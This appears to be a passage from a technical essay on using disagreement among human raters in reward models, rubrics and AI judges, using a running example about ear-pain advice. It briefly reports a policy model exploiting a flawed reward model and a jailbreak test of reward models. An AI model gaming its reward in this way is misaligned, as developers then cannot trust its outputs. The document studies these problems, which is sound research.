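The Borda count doesn't account for how strongly people feel. That hurt the students who needed the grant, but it also prevents a few judges with extreme preferences from deciding the outcome for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving the most extreme preferences more weight could be dangerous.

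A deployed model also has to give the parent an answer. When doctors accept only the advice they prefer, always writing A satisfies more of them than reproducing their 60/40 split. So there is a good case for a model that always gives one answer, provided the developers have looked for answers like D before choosing A. The developers could use the original votes to decide where to look, because a 6-to-4 result shows that A leaves four doctors in ten dissatisfied, which the majority's verdict alone doesn't show.

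## How can training make use of disagreement?

How a developer should use a 6-to-4 vote depends on why the doctors split. If some of them misread answer A, more votes will average out the mistakes. If they assumed different things about the child, the developer can put the missing facts into the prompt or train the model to ask for them. If they weigh benefit and harm differently, neither more votes nor more facts will make them agree. The developer then has to learn more than one set of preferences, or train the model to set out the options.

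### Vote shares instead of majority labels

The simplest change is to store the vote as a share, also known as a *soft label*, so that six votes out of ten become 0.6 instead of a win for A. If *c* is the share and *p* is the probability that the reward model gives to A winning, the loss on the pair is

$$L = -c \log p - (1-c) \log (1-p)$$

This equals the average loss over the ten separate votes, so it is again lowest at *p* = 0.6. Training on shares differs from training on separate votes only when panels vary in size, because separate votes give more weight to pairs with more judges. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), an overview of how voting theory applies to AI, notes that single labels are still more common, although soft labels have improved predictions in several settings.

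Most datasets have too few judges per pair to reliably estimate the share who prefer each response. If opinion is split 60/40, two judges agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, so more than half the time their labels show no disagreement. In about three in ten of those cases, both judges have chosen the response that the minority prefers. The recorded share for either response is 0% or 100% when the two judges agree and 50% when they disagree, so it can never be 60%.

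| Judges | All agree, if opinion is split 60/40 | All agree, if opinion is split 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 82% |
| 3 | 28% | 73% |
| 5 | 9% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 35% |

Researchers who train on the share of people who preferred each response have to work around comparisons with only one label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) discards these comparisons from one of its datasets, and in another it uses votes from reward models instead of people. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses shares where there are several votes and treats a single vote as correct.

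Having only a few votes per pair harms training less than it harms measurement. A reward model learns from many similar pairs at once, so errors in the vote shares of individual pairs tend to cancel out. But checking whether the model is right to predict that 60% of people will prefer one response in a particular pair requires asking many people about that pair. A developer could collect one vote on most pairs and ten on each pair in a random sample, then use the sample to check the model's predictions.

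Asking judges how strongly they prefer an answer may be a cheaper source of similar information. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3, a public dataset with several judges per pair. It set aside one judge at a time and kept the cases in which all the others had chosen the same answer. The stronger the preference those others had stated, the more likely the judge set aside was to agree. This suggests that developers who discard these ratings lose information about how likely other judges are to agree, though the test doesn't show how to convert "much better" into a probability.

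More labels don't always produce a clear verdict. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer-science students judged 720 pairs of answers, with two students for each pair. The two gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs and chose opposite answers on 19%. The students had also rated each answer separately, and the researchers used those ratings to calculate two more preference labels for each pair. With the added labels, agreement on the pairs that had divided the students most rose from far below chance to slightly below it, which still left no clear winner.

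The sets of items on which the students had large disagreements also differed between the two formats, overlapping by only about a quarter. Disagreement can therefore depend on how the developer asked the question as well as on the answers.

### Experiments that keep or discard the disagreement

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry reward models on vote shares and on majority labels from the same datasets. They tested the models on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual verdict, so lower is better.

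| Training data | RewardBench, accuracy | RewardBench, Brier | PPE-P, accuracy | PPE-P, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, shares | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, shares | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Training on vote shares did better than training on majority labels in three of the four comparisons, by both measures, but clearly worse in the fourth. The choice mattered more once the researchers trained a small language model against the MultiPref reward models. A larger reward model, standing in for human judges, graded the results. When the training used the reward model built on majority labels, the grades soon fell because the language model had learned to exploit that reward model's flaws. The Bradley–Terry model built on vote shares did not lead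 to the same quick decline, but a more elaborate reward model built on the same shares did, so keeping the votes does not always prevent this problem.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender on a five-point scale, for toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven language models with DPO on differently processed versions of the toxicity ratings, and used another language model to score the toxicity of the outputs.

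| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 training labels, about three times as many as keeping one rating per answer, while requiring unanimity discards most of the answers.

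The result for averaging is more informative, because averaging also leaves one label per answer but did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Suppose three people rate an answer's toxicity as 1, 1 and 5. The majority rating is 1, but the average rounds to 2, so the person who found the answer toxic still has some influence. That influence may have mattered more than a full record of who disagreed. Majority voting may also have lost some data, because it produces no label when three raters give three different ratings. Lower toxicity does not show that a model reflects people's views fairly, which this experiment did not measure.

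### Adding the missing facts or asking for them

When doctors disagree because they assumed different things about a child, a developer can specify the facts before anyone votes. The doctors would compare A with B once for a child whose ear began to hurt this morning and again for a child who has been in pain for three days. Dr Cole and Dr Shah might then agree in both cases, and the reward model could learn that the duration of the pain matters. The developer can specify the parents' wishes in the same way.

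The data can also lack facts about the judging. Anthropic's public comparisons mix votes on helpfulness with votes on harmlessness, and a developer who knows which is which can train two reward models and combine them deliberately. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this often isn't possible, because the data may not include the context. Two judges might read the same instructions differently.

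Training on complete prompts doesn't help when a parent leaves out the facts, so the model also has to learn to ask for them. In the earlier example of the unmentioned condition, asking first was worth 0.08 more on average than recommending antibiotics to everyone, so asking is worthwhile if the trouble it causes reduces that value by less than 0.08. A judge who compares only the opening replies sees the trouble but not the benefit, which comes after the parent has answered. To reward useful questions properly, developers would have to judge whole conversations.

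Scores from language models can also discourage clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues had a language model score replies to ambiguous requests on a ten-point scale. Replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, while replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. A model trained to raise those scores would learn to list possible interpretations instead of asking which one the user meant.

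### Reward models that predict a distribution

A developer who doesn't know why judges disagree can still train a reward model to predict where they will. Siththaranjan and colleagues do this with *distributional preference learning*, which has two forms. Both replace an answer's single score with a distribution of scores, meant to represent how the answer's value varies with the hidden context.

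The *mean-and-variance* form gives each answer two numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It treats the answer's value to a randomly chosen judge as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. The chance that a judge prefers D to A is then

$$P(D \text{ preferred to } A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_D - \mu_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_A^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The loss on each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer that won, as in ordinary reward modelling.

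The votes don't state the spread, so the model has to infer it from how an answer fares against rivals of different strength. Suppose two answers both have a mean of 0, but one has a spread of 0.5 and the other, which divides people, has a spread of 3. Each faces a strong rival with a mean of 2 and a weak rival with a mean of −2, both with a spread of 1:

| | Beats the strong rival | Beats the weak rival |
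|---|---|---|
| Spread of 0.5 | 4% | 96% |
| Spread of 3 | 26% | 74% |

Some judges love a divisive answer and others hate it, so it wins some votes against a strong answer and loses some to a weak one.

The *categorical* form uses a fixed list of evenly spaced scores and gives each answer a probability for every score. The chance that D beats A is the total probability of the combinations in which D's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. The loss is again the negative logarithm. This form can represent two opposed camps, with half the judges at the bottom of the scale and half at the top, which a normal distribution can't do because its peak is always in the middle.

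Siththaranjan and colleagues also use the distributions to measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average variance within an answer}}$$

An *r*² of 1 would mean that the text of the answers explains all the variation in their worth. For the mean-and-variance form, *r*² was 0.89 on Anthropic's helpfulness votes, 0.77 on the harmlessness votes, and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical form gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, which aren't comparable with the first form's figures. Both forms gave their lowest value on the combined data, so both detected that it mixed two standards, although nobody had labelled the votes by standard.

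A developer can use the distribution cautiously by scoring each answer at a low percentile instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the first percentile on their jailbreak test, where a standard reward model trained on the combined votes preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. When they ranked answers by the mean, the distributional models did worse, at 30.5% and 32.1%. At the first percentile, the rates fell to 20.3% for the mean-and-variance model and 13.4% for the categorical one. Both models were about 66% accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

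This kind of caution helps the child with the unmentioned condition. Waiting is worth nothing to one child in five, while antibiotics are worth 0.9 to everyone, so a low percentile favours antibiotics. But it would also count against answer D, which nine doctors in ten prefer and one strongly dislikes. A low percentile gives the most influence to the most dissatisfied judges, whether they have noticed a danger or merely dislike questions.

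### Detecting the pairs that divide people

Zhang and colleagues changed the mean-and-variance method to use more of what judges recorded. Their model predicts the difference between two answers' scores and uses fixed boundaries to convert it into a verdict. A difference of less than 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. If two answers have equal mean scores and the combined spread is 1, the model predicts 38% ties and 13% significant preferences. If the combined spread is 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% significant preferences, half for each answer.

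Training adjusts the means and spreads until these predicted percentages match the judges' actual verdicts as closely as possible, measured by KL divergence. The method also allows for judges who give similar answers similar scores. The combined variance is

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where the correlation ρ is higher for pairs that more judges called a tie. After training, the program flags a pair as divided if the gap between the two means is small relative to the spreads.

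For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the share of judges who would give each rating from 1 to 5. They measure how divisive an answer is by multiplying the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. An answer predicted to get 30% of each scores 0.09, and one predicted to get only 3s scores 0.

They measured detection with the test described earlier, which compares a divided pair with an agreed one. The result is the *AUROC*, the probability that a detector ranks the divided pair as more divided. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

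| Reward model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, AUROC | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority verdicts | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, earlier loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best figure for each dataset is about 0.16 higher than the best Bradley–Terry model trained by Zhang and colleagues achieved. The earlier loss, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences, detected some divided pairs but became much worse at picking the preferred answer. The new version avoided that decline. But an AUROC of 0.648 means that, given a divided pair and an undivided one, the detector ranks the wrong pair as more divided over a third of the time. It could help a developer decide which pairs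 to send to extra judges, but it could not replace those judges.

### What the variance cannot distinguish

Plain votes don't determine the size of the spread. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. For example, a 60/40 vote on one pair could come from means 0.25 apart with a combined spread of 1, or from means 2.5 apart with a combined spread of 10. They also found that the means and spreads learned from votes alone were strongly correlated, so the spread added little.

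Zhang and colleagues' fixed boundaries remove part of this ambiguity, because tripling every number would change the predicted share of ties. Fang and colleagues instead add two yes-or-no labels for each answer, which show whether it clears a low threshold and whether it clears a high one. A doctor might be asked whether an answer is acceptable and whether it is excellent. Suppose the thresholds are at −1 and 1 on the score scale:

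| | Clears the low threshold | Clears the high threshold | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary answer | 84% | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| A divisive answer | 60% | 40% | 0 | 4 |

The two percentages give two equations, which are enough to find the two unknowns. Using the MultiPref data, Fang and colleagues found that models trained with these labels scored 78.4% to 82.1% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for the mean-and-variance model without them. The models trained with the labels also continued to perform well throughout reinforcement learning, and training with half the labels worked nearly as well as training with all of them.

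However, those labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, because the datasets had no suitable human labels. Some of the improvement may simply come from learning from a capable second judge. Labels from a single judge are also weak evidence of how people differ. Human labels would be better, and people can supply them. Chua and colleagues, for example, asked Malaysian participants to mark each answer as acceptable or not.

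Developers can know the size of a spread without knowing its cause. Dr Shah's lapse of attention on a Friday, a missing fact about the child and a lasting difference in values can all widen it in the same way. Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous votes can't be used to distinguish wavering from lasting disagreement. Their proof applies here too, because a more elaborate model doesn't add information to the votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the answers with a large spread and try to work out what the judges disagreed about.

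### Separate rewards for different judges

A distribution for each answer also doesn't record who holds which opinion. Suppose a parent receives two pieces of advice, and each piece pleases half the doctors and annoys the other half. If the same half likes both pieces, some doctors will be completely satisfied and others not at all. If one half likes the first piece and the other half likes the second, every doctor will be partly satisfied. The distribution for each piece is the same in both cases. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, use an example of this kind to argue that a sequence of decisions requires a complete reward function for each group, though they accept that a distribution is enough for a single answer.

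The most direct solution is to give the reward model the judge's identity. It then learns a score for each combination of prompt, answer and judge, so answer B can score 2 for Dr Cole and −1 for Dr Shah. Most judges provide too few votes to learn from separately. A personalised reward model can instead represent each judge by a short list of numbers, inferred from that judge's choices, so that what it learns from one judge helps it predict the choices of others with similar tastes. According to Dsouza and Kovatchev, Poddar and colleagues (2024) used this approach to distinguish users with different preferences and improved on existing methods by 10% to 25%. Zhang and colleagues caution that Poddar and colleagues simulated the disagreements, choosing what the users disagreed about and how often. Fang and colleagues list newer examples, including *PAL* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which aims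 to personalise a reward model with little data.

Personalisation requires some evidence of what each new user wants, and a parent who asks one question about a sore ear has provided none. The votes in the training data may also be unsuitable for personalisation, since they record the doctors' preferences rather than the parents'.

Modelling groups of raters requires less data than modelling individuals, but it explains less of the disagreement. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on ratings from men and women, liberals and conservatives, and Black and White participants. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than those trained on men's, a difference of 0.035. Scores for emotional awareness were just under 0.05 higher when models were trained on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives', or on White participants' ratings rather than Black participants'.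 These differences were consistent across seven models but small. Agreement on toxicity within each group was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.44, so knowing a rater's group does little to predict how that person will rate a particular answer.

### Finding the groups without labels

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' method looks for groups when nobody has recorded who voted. It searches for a set of reward functions that are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning roughly that no other function satisfies all the same votes and at least one more. If there is no noise in the votes, the best function for each group has this property. The search keeps a pool of candidate functions and repeats these steps:

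1. It shuffles all the votes into a random order.
2. It takes the first vote and removes every candidate that ranks the two answers the other way. If that would remove all of them, it keeps them all.
3. It continues with the next vote until one candidate remains or the votes run out, then copies a survivor into a new pool.
4. When the new pool is full, it changes each candidate slightly at random and starts again.

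If a shuffle puts a vote for A over B first, candidates that favour waiting remain, and if it puts a vote for B over A first, candidates that favour antibiotics remain. After many shuffles the pool should contain both kinds, whereas a single fitted score would be a compromise between them. The developer can then use a few votes from a new user to choose the function that fits them best. In a simulation with two groups, the researchers recovered a suitable function for each using a number of votes equal to 2% of the training set.

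On the same jailbreak test that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, the average score across the pool was higher for the harmful answer 17.6% of the time, compared with 25.1% for standard training. Scoring each answer at the tenth percentile of the pool reduced this to 15.0%, slightly worse than the 13.4% for the cautious categorical model. Accuracy on helpfulness was about 66%, roughly two percentage points below standard training. The method takes little compute because it adjusts only the last layer of an existing reward model. For a model with seven billion parameters, this took less than an hour on one processor.

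The proof assumes that votes contain no noise, but doctors' votes do. A mistaken vote can come first in a shuffle and protect a candidate that represents nobody. The method therefore suits lasting differences between judges better than occasion noise, where the same judge votes differently at different times. A developer would want repeat votes from the same judges before trusting the groups it finds.

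Once a developer has a reward function for each group, they can train the language model on a *worst-off-group objective*, which is to maximise the average reward of whichever group does worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) is an example. In the case of the unmentioned condition, this objective favours antibiotics, as the low percentile did, which is sensible. But suppose antibiotics were worth only 0.1 to children without the condition. The objective would still favour antibiotics, because the worst-off group would get 0.1 from them and 0 from waiting, although the average value would fall from 0.8 to 0.26. The result also depends on how the groups are defined, since a group of one careless judge would count as much as any other group.

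### Three forms of pluralism

Different rewards still leave open what the model should write to a parent. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways in which a model could reflect a range of views:

- *Overton pluralism* means presenting the range of reasonable answers in one response. The parent learns that doctors may recommend either watching the child or starting antibiotics, along with the reasons for each. Advice to ignore a fever of 40 °C stays out, because no reasonable doctor would give it.
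- *Steerable pluralism* means adapting to a particular perspective on request. A parent who wants to avoid antibiotics unless they are necessary gets answer A, with instructions for when to seek help. A parent who asks what British guidance recommends hears about the back-up prescription.
- *Distributional pluralism* means matching the frequencies of views in a population. If 60% of doctors would wait, the model recommends waiting in 60% of its responses and antibiotics in the other 40%.

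*Modular Pluralism* (2024) tests such behaviour. For the first form, it measures what percentage of a list of relevant values appears in a response, and has people choose which of two responses better reflects a range of views. For the second, it asks a model to answer from the perspective of a specified demographic group.

The first two forms fit the ear-pain question well, and answer D combines them by asking about the child and then explaining what each reply would mean. But a response that covers every reasonable view can be too long for a worried parent, and one that follows the parent's wishes may also follow a mistaken belief. Developers can train a model to give either form of response with the methods already described, by writing such answers as demonstrations or including them in the pairs that doctors compare.

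Giving each answer as often as doctors do is hard to defend for an individual patient. Two children with identical symptoms would receive different advice because of a random draw. The percentages may reflect local habits and mistakes, so they don't measure the chance that an option is right for a particular child. They may also combine different kinds of patient, as when doctors give antibiotics only to children whose eardrums are bulging. The developer would also have to choose which doctors to match, since American and British doctors work from different guidelines.

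The third form is more useful when the population is the subject, for example when a researcher wants to predict survey results, but the model still needs good data about that population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes an earlier method that simulates different communities, such as Democrats and Republicans in the United States, with separate language models and weights them by their share of the population. That works only if each model represents its community accurately, which is difficult to test. *Distributional Alignment* instead trains on recorded human answers, with the distribution of values known for every question.

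## Do written grading criteria and AI judges remove the disagreement?

A rubric removes some of the disagreement about what to look for in an answer. Doctors can still disagree about which criteria belong in the rubric, how much each should count and whether a particular answer meets them. If a language model grades the answer, it gives one verdict per criterion, and the reward no longer shows that doctors would have disagreed.

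### From a list of criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a simple formula for turning a rubric into a reward. Each prompt has its own list of criteria. Criterion *j* has a weight *w*ⱼ, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose Dr Shah writes three criteria for the parent's question about ear pain. The criteria and weights are invented:

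| Criterion | Weight | A (wait) | B (antibiotics now) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends pain relief | 3 | Met | Met |
| Avoids antibiotics that the child probably doesn't need | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Keeps the risk of complications as low as possible | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 7/10 = 0.70 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

Dr Cole accepts the same criteria and agrees with every verdict in the table, but she once treated a child with mastoiditis and gives the last criterion a weight of 6. The weights now add up to 13, so A gets 7/13, or 0.54, and B gets 9/13, or 0.69, which reverses their order.

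Training on this reward works as in RLHF, except that the scores come from a second language model, the *judge*, rather than a reward model fitted to votes. The judge checks each answer against each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt.

Averaging the two doctors' weights doesn't preserve their disagreement. The last criterion would get 4.5, and B would beat A by 7.5 points to 7. Strong optimisation could then exaggerate that half-point lead, as it does with a narrow vote. With a rubric, though, the doctors can see which weight they disagree about and discuss it before training starts.

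Gunjal and colleagues set their weights by hand, giving 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones and 0.3 to optional ones. They also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better overall, but it leaves the weighting to the judge, and nobody can see how much each criterion counted.

### Do rubrics make better rewards than preferences?

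*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists with reward models on everyday instructions. A large language model wrote a weighted checklist for each instruction and scored two answers on every item. The researchers then used DPO to train a smaller model on these pairs, treating the answer with the higher weighted score as the preferred one. In other runs, they let an existing reward model choose the preferred answer, or asked the same large model to judge without a checklist.

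| What chose the preferred answer | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the model before this training) | 77 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76 | 83.5 |
| Large model without a checklist | 75 | 76.1 |
| Large model with a checklist | 79 | 84.1 |

IFEval tests whether answers follow formatting instructions, and InFoBench measures how many of an instruction's requirements an answer meets. Both measure something close to what a checklist rewards. On AlpacaEval, which tests more general requests, the Skywork reward model did much better than checklists. Checklists were the only method that improved results on all five benchmarks in the study, so the evidence suggests they are more consistent, though not better for every kind of task.

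The comparison between the last two rows is the most informative because the same model did the judging in both. Without a checklist, its judgements made the smaller model slightly worse, and with one they made it better, so writing the criteria down helped. But there is much more room to disagree about what belongs on a checklist for a question about antibiotics than on one for an instruction to use three commas.

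Gunjal and colleagues ran a medical test, though they did not include a reward model trained on preferences. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
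| Rubrics written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

SFT on expert answers came last, but this may not be because examples can't capture expert judgement. HealthBench grades answers with doctors' rubrics, so training on rubrics prepared models for that kind of test. Those models were also trained on their own answers, which SFT doesn't allow.

The last two rows are close enough that a developer might have a model write the rubrics instead of doctors. But a rubric based on one reference answer can favor that answer's side of a disagreement. If the reference answer recommends waiting, the criteria will probably reward waiting, and the rubric will contain no more information about the other doctors' opinions than the demonstration did.

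### Which criteria belong?

Answer D asks about the fever and the child's history before recommending anything. Even if it also mentions pain relief, it meets only the first of Dr Shah's three criteria and scores 0.30, the lowest of the three answers. If she adds the criterion "asks for missing facts that would change the advice", with a weight of 10, D rises to 13/20, or 0.65, while A falls to 0.35 and B to 0.30. Whether training teaches the model to ask questions therefore depends on whether somebody thought to include that criterion.

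Experts also write criteria that contradict each other. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for use in Japan, and Japanese physicians checked every criterion. In one consultation, a breastfeeding woman who takes an antidepressant feels groggy. The original rubric adds seven points if an answer suggests that she might split or skip a dose, and subtracts ten if it recommends such a change without first consulting her psychiatrist. An answer could receive both scores for the same advice. Hisada and colleagues attribute the contradiction to merging several physicians' criteria. Their reviewers resolved it by replacing the seven-point reward with a ten-point penalty.

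Other criteria are right in one country and wrong in another. In a consultation about chest pain, the original rubric gives credit for the Brazilian emergency numbers. One answer gave 119, the correct number in Japan, and scored 0.51 on a direct translation of the rubric and 0.84 on the adapted version. A rubric for the ear-pain question would have the same problem, since British and American guidance differ on answer B.

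### Does the answer meet the criterion?

Doctors can approve a criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. In the Japanese project, two physicians reviewed each rubric and, in the same session, graded one model answer against it. Both approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes. But on the 911 criteria whose wording was the same for both graders, they gave the same verdict 75.6% of the time. Their 24.4% disagreement rate is close to that in HealthBench, where doctors split on 22.5% of cases.

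Hisada and colleagues also report this agreement as a *balanced F1* of 0.756. Balanced F1 is the average of two scores, one for the verdict "met" and one for "not met". If both doctors say "met" *a* times, both say "not met" *d* times, and they split *s* times, then

$$F_{\text{met}} = \frac{2a}{2a+s}, \qquad F_{\text{not met}} = \frac{2d}{2d+s}, \qquad \text{balanced } F1 = \frac{F_{\text{met}} + F_{\text{not met}}}{2}$$

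The two doctors from the beginning both accepted 70 answers, both rejected 10 and split on 20. They agreed 80% of the time, but their balanced F1 is only 0.69, the average of 0.875 for acceptance and 0.5 for rejection. The measure prevents easy agreement on the common verdict from hiding disagreement on the rare one. In the Japanese data, the two verdicts were about equally common, so balanced F1 and percentage agreement are nearly the same. Kappa for those data was 0.51.

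### Model judges compared with doctors

In the Japanese project, Hisada and colleagues measured nine model judges against final labels, which a group that included physicians had settled after reviewing the disagreements. The models' balanced F1 ranged from 0.795 to 0.851. The two physicians scored higher against the same labels, at 0.858 and 0.898, though their own verdicts had helped to determine those labels. The physicians' balanced F1 against each other was lower than any model's score, at 0.756, but another physician's verdicts were a harder target than the final labels.

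A smaller check used 52 cases for which individual doctors' verdicts on English answers were public. The model judges scored about 0.67 against the doctors, while the doctors scored 0.728 against each other. So the models' apparent lead disappeared when they were compared with individual doctors instead of a settled verdict.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* makes a fairer comparison. Five language models answered 3,800 short questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Ten physicians marked the answers without discussing them, and could abstain if they lacked the expertise. All ten marked the answers to a core set of 200 questions, with a reference answer in view, and their mean kappa on that set was 0.612.

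The researchers then compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.709. Agreement tends to be higher with a majority than with one colleague because the majority averages out individual lapses. The nine model judges scored from 0.327 to 0.694 against the majority of the panel, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, did about as well as a typical physician.

Of the five judges that marked their own answers, four were 8 to 16 percentage points more generous than judges from other model families were to the same answers. Using a model to reward its own answers could therefore reinforce its existing faults.

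An AI judge that matches one panel on one task may not match doctors on the next. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given in seven studies. They asked three leading models to score the same answers with the same published rubrics. They counted a model as agreeing with the doctors if its score fell within one point on a scale from 0 to 5, or within 10% on the other scales.

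| Task | Doctors with each other | Closest of the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing published hospital cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Diagnosing emergency patients | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Writing consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Explaining a diagnosis, on a 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Choosing tests and treatment | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

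No model matched the doctors on all five tasks. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with them 68% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. Gemini and the doctors both gave those answers an average score of 74%, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. Switching judges could therefore change a model's reward as much as a real change in its answers would.

Claude was the strictest of the three models on published hospital cases, with an average score of 71% against the doctors' 88%, but the most lenient on emergency patients, with 82% against 78%. A developer therefore can't correct for a strict judge by adding a fixed number of points to its scores. Similarly, disagreements among the HealthBench doctors mostly depended on the case.

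Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on doctors' scores for 93 answers to just two cases, and its agreement on the 19-point rubric rose from 46% to 61%. They point out that such a judge inherits the preferences of the doctors who supplied the scores. That is a limitation if a developer wants a neutral grader, but a developer could also use it to study disagreement, by training one judge on British doctors' scores and another on American doctors' scores, then looking for the answers on which the two judges differ.

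### Why average agreement says little about divided cases

A judge can match doctors' average agreement without knowing anything about the cases that divide them. Suppose doctors grade 100 answers. They are unanimous on 80 and split 60/40 on the other 20. Four judges all give the right verdict on the easy 80 but treat the divided ones differently:

| Judge | Agreement with a random doctor on the 20 divided answers | Agreement on all 100 |
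|---|---|---|
| Another doctor | 52% | 90.4% |
| A model that always sides with the majority | 60% | 92% |
| A model that tosses a coin | 50% | 90% |
| A model that always sides with the minority | 40% | 88% |

The overall figures lie within four points of each other because they mostly reflect the easy answers. The coin-tossing model scores almost as well as a doctor, and the model that always sides with the majority scores better than a doctor because it never gives the view of the other 40%. A developer could not tell from any of these judges' verdicts which 20 answers were divided.

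Comparing an AI judge with a panel's majority verdict further hides disagreement within the panel. In the German study, an answer that six physicians accepted and four rejected counted the same as one that all ten accepted. The comparison also left out the 21 answers, about 2% of the core set, that had no majority verdict.

Abstentions could have revealed some of the uncertainty, but the models rarely abstained. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer, and two of the most accurate, including Gemini 3 Flash, never abstained.

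Asking a judge the same question many times is unlikely to solve this on its own. When Chandak and colleagues repeatedly gave models the same medical dilemmas, the models' answers varied no more on the cases that divided doctors than on other cases. A better test would be to have the judge estimate what share of doctors would accept an answer, then compare its estimates with the votes of a large panel. The rubric formula could use these estimates directly, since *c*ⱼ can be a fraction instead of 0 or 1.

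### Judges that pick a winner anyway

Model judges that compare two answers are just as decisive when people are divided. Zhang and colleagues gave a model judge pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with the option of calling a tie, and counted how often it named a winner:

| Human verdicts on the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Tied | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
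| Strongly divided | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named a winner at least as often on pairs where people strongly disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. Naming a winner can be correct even when people disagree, since a three-to-one vote has a winner. But a developer who trains on the judge's verdicts will treat both kinds of pair alike.

The judge also consistently favoured certain kinds of response. When people were divided over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers were refusals, it favoured those that suggested professional help or another solution. Refusals that plainly stated the model's inability to comply lost 71% of comparisons with refusals that didn't. A developer might reasonably want a model to refuse whenever a substantial minority of people would find an answer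 unsafe, but this judge would mark that model down for doing so.

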